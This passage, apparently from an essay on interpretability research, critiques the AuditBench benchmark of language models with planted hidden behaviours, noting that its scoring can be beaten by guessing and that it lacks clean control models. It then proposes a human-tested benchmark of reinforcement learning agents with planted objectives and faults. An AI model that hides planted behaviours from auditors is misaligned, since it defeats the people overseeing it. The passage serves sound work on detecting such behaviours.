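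AuditBench doesn't yet test whether explanations help people, since no subset of it has been tested on people. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so it also can't measure how often an investigator wrongly accuses a normal model. The scoring is lenient because it allows ten guesses. Someone who had read the published list of 14 behaviours could submit any ten and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with its best tool. A benchmark therefore needs secret behaviours, and its maintainers have to replace them as they become known.

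### Building one for reinforcement learning agents

AuditBench covers only language models. XRL-Bench offers standard tests of explanations for reinforcement learning agents, but it is meant to reduce reliance on human evaluation. Earlier experiments have tried many of the parts needed for a benchmark that tests explanations on people, including the Ms. Pacman agents with different goals, the altered CoinRun levels and the StarCraft II agent with planted faults.

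A benchmark could combine these, with several agents for each objective and some agents with no planted fault. Participants would predict how each agent would behave in familiar and unfamiliar situations, and researchers would check the predictions against repeated runs of that agent.

The baselines should include an ordinary recording of the agent playing. Small agents take little compute to train compared with large language models, so researchers could plant new objectives for each round of testing, before participants or simulated users could learn the answers.
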